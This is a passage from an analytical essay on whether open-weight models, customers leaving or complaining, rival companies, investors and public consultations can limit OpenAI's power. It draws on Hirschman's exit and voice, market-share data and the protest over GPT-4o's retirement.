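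Sixteen months is a long time for OpenAI to go without releasing a new open model if it could afford to train one and feared that the world would build on Chinese models. It may have decided that the safety risk had grown, or that the first release had brought in too little business, but it has not given a reason.

### How far behind the open models are

The gap between the best open and closed models has grown and shrunk over time. DeepSeek's R1 narrowed the gap in early 2025, but o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro widened it again, according to an Artificial Analysis report that Digitimes summarised. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about four months. Kimi K3, released two months later, beat leading American models on some benchmarks, so the gap may have shrunk, at least for some kinds of work.

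An organisation that relies on gpt-oss is much further behind. The larger model roughly matched o4-mini, which OpenAI had released in April 2025 and which was not its best model even then. At the end of November 2026, gpt-oss users were therefore at least 19 months behind what OpenAI was selling, nearly five times the lag that Epoch AI estimated for the best open models. When it was released, gpt-oss was close to the best open models, but it has not improved since, while Chinese companies have kept releasing newer ones.

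Both figures compare open models with closed ones that customers can buy. OpenAI has its own models before customers do, by about four weeks for GPT-6 Astra and probably more, so anyone relying on the best open model is perhaps five months or more behind OpenAI's researchers. That delay doesn't matter for checking a doctor's notes, but it could matter a great deal to someone trying to find the same software flaws as an attacker who has the newer model.

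### Whose open models limit OpenAI

The release does limit OpenAI in one respect. The company can't close the practice's copy of gpt-oss, raise its price or change how it behaves, and it can't expect people to keep paying for a hosted service that is worse than gpt-oss. In Pettit's terms, OpenAI no longer dominates the practice with respect to this model. But OpenAI chose how good the model would be, and the model stays at its August 2025 level. It therefore protects people a little less every month, except those whose work it already does well.

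Open models from other companies limit OpenAI's power more than gpt-oss does, because OpenAI doesn't control how good they are. When Anthropic's closed model was no help to Hugging Face's staff during the July 2026 attack, they turned to GLM 5.2 from China, though they could have downloaded gpt-oss for free. One emergency doesn't prove much, and they may have had reasons particular to that day, but people under pressure tend to choose the tool they think will work.

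The history of gpt-oss is better evidence. For nearly six years, people asked OpenAI to publish the weights of another language model, and it didn't. It changed its mind within months of DeepSeek's success, and Altman has acknowledged that Chinese open models were a large part of the reason. Outsiders had changed what OpenAI did without its permission, which its hundreds of millions of users had not done by using ChatGPT.

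Albergotti suggested that OpenAI's release might weaken its strongest free competitors. If gpt-oss became popular enough, companies such as Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek might invest less in their own open models. The Chinese companies show no sign of being discouraged. Meta's case is less clear, since Mark Zuckerberg suggested in the summer of 2025, before gpt-oss came out, that the company might publish less.

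How much these models limit OpenAI therefore depends on what a handful of other companies do. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek can keep their next models closed, for the same commercial reasons that OpenAI has. If the American government banned Chinese models, the practice would have its copy of gpt-oss and whatever Nvidia, Reflection and other American companies published.

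## Whether customers and rivals can discipline OpenAI

Most people who use ChatGPT will never download a model. If they want OpenAI to behave differently, they can stop using its products or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), his book on how customers and members can stop a firm, organisation or state from getting worse. Exit hurts a firm by taking away customers, who don't have to explain why they left. Customers who use voice tell the firm what is wrong, but this takes more effort, and a firm can more easily ignore people who have nowhere else to go.

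Hirschman thought exit, meaning customers leaving a firm, worked best when some customers were alert and others inert. The alert ones warn the firm of a lapse by leaving, and the inert ones keep it in business long enough to correct the mistake. So a billion users might discipline OpenAI even if most of them never think about it, as long as enough of the others would leave and losing them would hurt OpenAI.

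### Who the users are

ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026. More than 100 million people were paying by the start of December, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). That is about 8.5% of weekly users. The share was roughly 5% in July 2025, and OpenAI did not expect it to reach 8.5% until 2030, according to ARY News' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports* (2025). OpenAI seems to have reached that share four years early. However, the new total includes seats that businesses buy for their staff, according to ITHome's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Has Over 1.2 Billion Weekly Users* (2026, title translated from Chinese), so the two percentages may not be comparable.

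About 80% of ChatGPT's weekly users had masculine first names in early 2023, but women had overtaken men by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says more women than men now use ChatGPT*. OpenAI doesn't ask users their gender, so it infers gender from first names and excludes names it can't classify. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that users with feminine names send well over half of the messages in Brazil and Poland, while men still dominate in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali.

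ChatGPT is also spreading to poorer countries. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, estimated in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025, and found faster growth in lower-income countries. The academic economist David Deming was also a co-author. Later figures from OpenAI show a similar pattern, with the fastest relative growth in Africa and Asia, although fast relative growth is easier from a low base. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), Tanzania rose from 102nd to 96th in messages per person in early 2026 and Haiti rose from 91st to 82nd. Both were still far behind Austria, which rose to 11th.

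AI use also varies widely within countries. India's ten largest cities have about half of its AI users but less than 10% of its people, according to *OpenAI ranks India among top AI markets globally, highlights adoption gap*. Chatterji and colleagues found that people use ChatGPT for work more often if they are educated and in well-paid professions. More than 70% of all messages were unrelated to work.

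### The capability overhang

OpenAI itself argues that having an account is not enough. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI can do and what people ordinarily do with it. The company measured this gap by counting the reasoning tokens its models used on each person's requests. Among people on the same $20-a-month plan, power users, defined as those at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many as typical users. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber, even without counting the coding tools that the company's engineers mostly use.

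Many people with better accounts also leave features unused. Among monthly users of ChatGPT Enterprise, which large companies buy, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning. OpenAI calls access "the admission ticket" and says people also need "agency", meaning the ability and incentive to use AI in real work. OpenAI thus concedes that people with the same tool can still get very different amounts out of it.

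This measure is flawed because someone who asks a short question and gets the right answer uses few reasoning tokens but may have lost nothing. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that OpenAI was equating heavy use with productivity, and that more use would primarily benefit OpenAI. Both objections seem fair, though a sevenfold gap among people who pay the same price is probably too large to come entirely from different needs.

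The overhang also affects who is likely to leave. Someone who uses ChatGPT to draft an occasional letter could get a similar one from any good chatbot, but has little reason to try another. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (March 2025), Ben Thompson told Altman that the motivated people who pay for ChatGPT would also try all the other models, while most people are content with a good free one that is already there. These two groups resemble Hirschman's alert and inert customers. If Thompson is right, the inert majority benefits because a few million people compare models for their own reasons.

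### Falling prices and rising bills

The price of a given level of AI has fallen fast. Researchers at Stanford University calculated in 2025 that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. The 7-cent model was Google's. Without rivals, OpenAI would still have saved money through better chips and smaller models, but it would have had less reason to pass the savings on to customers.

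The best models have not become cheaper in the same way. OpenAI charged developers $60 for a million tokens of GPT-4's output in March 2023, $10 for GPT-5's in August 2025 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra's in November 2026. Newer models also write far more tokens, because they reason at length and carry out long tasks, and developers pay for the reasoning as well as the answer. A 500-token answer from GPT-4 cost 3 cents, while a programming job that took Astra 500,000 tokens would cost $20. Some commentators conclude that AI is getting more expensive, but others reply that GPT-4 could not have done the job at all.

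Both sides would do better to compare models by the cost per completed task, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. A model with a lower price per attempt can easily cost more by this measure. Suppose one model costs $4 an attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, and another costs $12 and succeeds 80% of the time. The first costs $20 per success on average and the second $15. If somebody also spends ten minutes checking each attempt, at $60 an hour, the costs rise to $70 and $27.50.

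A customer can't tell from a price list which supplier is cheapest for her. She has to test the models on her own work, which a bank can afford to do and a translator probably can't. Competition has mostly given individuals more for the same price. ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since 2023, and the models it includes have improved greatly.

Competition seems to have affected OpenAI's prices. The company fell behind Anthropic by some measures in 2026, then regained momentum with better models, agents and "aggressive price cuts", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

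### Where customers can go

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share in late 2026 differ widely. The table compares two that use data from Similarweb, a company that estimates internet traffic.

| Assistant | Visits through a web browser, September 2026 | Visits to websites and mobile apps, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | 25.0% | 5% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 9.6% | 6.8% |
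| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4% |
| Grok (xAI) | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 1.5% | Not given |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The first column comes from Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable*, and the second from iXBT's *ChatGPT Took 81.4% of AI Assistant Traffic* (2026, title translated from Russian). ChatGPT does much better in the second because so many people use its app. Neither column covers AI inside other products, so both probably understate the use of Gemini and Copilot. They also leave out software that calls models through an API, which matters a lot to Anthropic. Visits also vary in length, from a few seconds to a whole afternoon.

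ChatGPT's share of web visits has fallen a good deal since October 2025, when it had 71.8%, Gemini 13.6% and Claude 2.3%. It fell mainly because rivals grew faster. Few people seem to have abandoned ChatGPT, since its own visits rose from about 5.7 billion in January to 5.9 billion in September. Its share has recovered slightly since April.

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Based on web visits, the chatbot market's score fell from about 5,400 in October 2025 to about 3,900 in September 2026. The count that includes apps gives a score of about 6,700. So the market became more competitive, at least on the web, but it is still highly concentrated by either count.

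Some people have evidently left ChatGPT for reasons other than price or quality. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) connects Claude's rise to two events in early 2026. In February, Anthropic advertised Claude during the Super Bowl as an ad-free chatbot, just as OpenAI was starting to show adverts to free users. Weeks later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app store. After users and some of OpenAI's staff objected to its own agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance within days.

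This is probably the best example of customers influencing what OpenAI does beyond its products. But the customers who left could not say which change would bring them back, and OpenAI and the Pentagon chose the new wording. OpenAI also kept the adverts, and its weekly users increased from 900 million to 1.2 billion between February and September.

Businesses can leave more gradually. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% of their companies used five or more models, some possibly from the same supplier. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, found the same year that only 11% of companies had switched suppliers in the previous 12 months, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Both findings can be true because a company with two suppliers can move half its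 work from one to the other in a week without ending either contract, as Cursor's customers could when OpenAI threatened to withdraw.

### What makes leaving hard

A chatbot that remembers its user is harder to replace. ChatGPT can draw on past conversations, so someone who has used it for two years may not have to explain her job, her health or her taste in books again. Altman told Stratechery that he wanted people to sign in to other services with a "personal AI that's gotten to know you over your life". He said this would be optional. Anthropic has tried to make switching easier with a tool that helps people copy what another chatbot remembers about them into Claude. The tool probably works well for facts about a person and less well for habits she has never put into words.

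Connected apps may make it harder for people to leave. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that act without being asked. A dot can monitor a user's email and calendar, sign in to websites with her saved passwords and, for American subscribers, pay for things once she confirms. Mediasat reports that OpenAI made dots available to everyone on the $20 plan in December, and that they are on by default for Enterprise customers. Someone who switches to another company's agent has to give that company the same permissions and trust it as much.

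People who have built tools with ChatGPT also have more to lose by switching. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch family doctor with about 4,300 patients, told OpenAI that her custom GPTs, which draft replies to patients from national guidelines, save her an estimated third of her time. She could write similar instructions for Gemini or Claude, but she would have to check all the replies again. Doctors like her are among the customers most likely to notice if ChatGPT gets worse, but switching would also take them some of the most work.

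Habit is harder to measure. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25%. The other 55% may have gone back to ChatGPT, started using Claude's app, or found that they didn't need a chatbot much.

Customers can still leave OpenAI, and in many countries switching chatbots is much easier than switching banks. But switching will probably get harder as assistants take on more of their users' work, so people who want a choice of suppliers in 2030 may benefit if rules on moving their data and permissions are in place well before then.

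### Competition among a few

Even customers who switch easily can only choose among the policies that companies offer. Hirschman noticed that competition can protect firms that share the same fault. Suppose three AI companies have 100 million customers each and all adopt a policy that people dislike. Every quarter, 10 million customers leave each company, with half going to each of the other two. Every company loses 10 million customers and gains 10 million, so none has a reason to change. The customers switch instead of complaining together, and Hirschman thought they might achieve more if they had only one company to blame.

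Something similar could happen in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic differed on adverts and on the Pentagon, so customers could choose between them. But both companies keep their best models closed, use new models internally before selling them, and choose what to disclose about their training methods. A customer who objects to any of these practices gains little by switching between the two companies. Open-weight models are another option, if she can accept one that is usually some months behind.

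New companies could in principle offer what the existing ones don't, but training a frontier model costs so much that only a handful of companies can try. Any agreement among them to go more slowly would further weaken customers' ability to discipline a company by leaving. If the leading companies adopted the shared limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026, nobody could leave one of them for a supplier with different limits. The limits might be very sensible, but customers would have no way to correct them if they were wrong.

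Rivalry still disciplines each company on anything that customers can easily compare. Altman told Stratechery that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 had been "a good wake-up call" and had changed his mind about what to offer for free. OpenAI had kept its reasoning models for subscribers, while DeepSeek gave everyone a similar one. He said that free users would get GPT-5, and in August hundreds of millions of them did, most of whom had never used DeepSeek.

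### What a billion users are worth

OpenAI would lose much more money if subscribers left than if free users did. Its adverts were bringing in about $1 billion a year in August 2026, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026). That is less than a dollar for each of the 1.1 billion people who don't pay. If 10 million of them left, OpenAI would lose around $9 million a year in advertising and save the cost of answering their questions. If 10 million subscribers cancelled a $20 monthly plan, it would lose $2.4 billion a year, about 5% of its revenue. So the people who use ChatGPT because it is free can put the least pressure on OpenAI by leaving, although its argument for wide access depends on them most.

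Free users are worth much more to OpenAI as a way to attract investment. The company was valued at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, about $1,000 for each weekly user, though investors were also paying for its business customers and its research. In March 2025 Thompson asked Altman which would be worth more in five years, a website with a billion daily users or the most advanced model. Altman chose the website and said he expected most models to become interchangeable quickly, "except the very, very leading edge". He compared AI to the transistor, which ended up in everything without making any one company dominant.

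This counts against the view that wide use limits OpenAI's power. Altman was talking about commercial value, and he also listed the best research and the cheapest computing as advantages. But if he is right, the billion users are one of the main things a rival with an equally good model would lack, and each memory and connected app makes it harder for those users to leave. TikTok and Uber also had large numbers of users, and they asked those users to lobby for them.

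OpenAI's accounts suggest that having so many users brings it less power than it might seem. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion, half of it from businesses, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026, title translated from Ukrainian). It was therefore spending about two dollars for every dollar it earned. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's own projections. Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter, with roughly 40 million customers. The two companies calculate revenue differently, but a company can evidently earn at least as much from far fewer customers.

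OpenAI's losses make it dependent on its investors. It had sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn but settled for less as investors became more cautious. A few dozen investment funds deciding whether to buy shares could put more pressure on OpenAI than hundreds of millions of free users. The funds care mainly about the value of their shares. This may coincide with what users want, but the funds have no particular reason to care whether power over AI is widely shared.

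### The protest over GPT-4o

Customers can change OpenAI's decisions by complaining, even when leaving would not work. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, people who had built their work around the old model protested, as did others who had come to think of it as a friend. In a question session on Reddit the next day, one user told Altman that GPT-5 felt like something wearing the skin of a dead friend. Others said they would cancel their subscriptions. Altman agreed to bring GPT-4o back, and within days paying users could choose it again. He wrote that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people relied on for their work, and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o.

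The protesters succeeded partly because OpenAI had just launched its most important product of the year and the criticism was dominating the news about it. The angriest people were also paying customers, and restoring an old model was cheap. Free users of ChatGPT did not get GPT-4o back.

In January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o. It put the model's daily use at 0.1%, but only paying users, about one in 18 weekly users at the time, could choose the model. If the 0.1% was a share of all users, roughly one in 50 of the people who could choose GPT-4o were still doing so daily. Users protested again, and some signed petitions, but OpenAI went ahead. It said their earlier complaints had influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust ChatGPT's tone and warmth.

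Hirschman's third term, loyalty, helps explain why users who wanted to keep GPT-4o lost. He thought loyal customers were more likely to stay and complain than to leave, which gives a firm time to improve. But their complaints have less influence if the firm doubts they will ever leave. People attached to GPT-4o could not take it to another company because only OpenAI had the weights. If OpenAI had published them, other companies could have sold access to the model.

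OpenAI may well have been right to retire the model. It faced lawsuits over suicides, and a strong attachment to a chatbot is not always good for the person who has it. The small, passionate group that protested also doesn't necessarily speak for the other billion users, who might prefer OpenAI to use the chips for something else. The protest shows that users can sometimes change a decision, but the company could reverse the change six months later without anyone else's agreement.

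### Asking the public

OpenAI has also invited people to give their views before it makes decisions. In May 2023 its nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. One winner had an AI system moderate small video discussions among strangers. Another developed a way to find a short list of statements that together represent a large group's opinions. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not be binding. When it reviewed the projects in January 2024, it reported that some teams had found people's views changing often and had struggled to recruit people less comfortable with technology. It then set up a Collective Alignment team to work on including public input in its models.

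In August 2025, that team published a study in which just over 1,000 people in several countries ranked possible answers to difficult requests, such as questions about politics or sex, and explained their choices. The researchers compared the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, and found that participants agreed with most of the rules. Where they disagreed, OpenAI clarified some of the wording, postponed a change on erotic writing for adults, and declined to let its models write political material tailored to particular people, although many participants would have allowed it.

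The refusal was reasonable, because AI that tailors political messages to millions of individuals could be dangerous, and a participant judging one answer at a time might not think of that. But OpenAI chose the questions, the participants and the rules to compare with their answers, and then decided which of their disagreements to accept. It also had no obligation to act on the result, which is a greater problem than the size of the sample. The study had one participant for about every 700,000 weekly users, but a sample of 1,000 can represent a large population fairly well if researchers choose it carefully.

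Facebook made a stronger promise in 2009, when it let users vote on changes to its rules and said the result would bind the company if at least 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed changes that included ending the votes themselves. Facebook had a billion users, so the result would have been binding only with 300 million votes, and the company made the changes. The company, now called Meta, later created an Oversight Board of outsiders and promised to follow its rulings on individual posts. A similar board could review OpenAI's decisions about particular accounts or refusals. Meta's board depends on Meta for its money and powers, but it can publicly overrule the company.

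### Whether people feel in control

Surveys suggest that using AI doesn't make most people feel in control of it. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that more than half of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and that nearly six in ten felt they had little or no control. A similar share of AI experts wanted more control, although they presumably use AI more than most people and understand it far better.

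A larger survey the same year, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two thirds said they used AI regularly, and 70% thought it needed regulation. Many people therefore want to use AI but also want someone other than its makers to set limits.

These surveys are only weak evidence about OpenAI. Pew asked about AI in general, and a person who says she has no control over it may be thinking of her employer's or bank's software rather than ChatGPT. It also takes no effort for people to tell an interviewer they want more control. A better test would ask the same people, before and after a year of using ChatGPT, how much influence they think they have over OpenAI.
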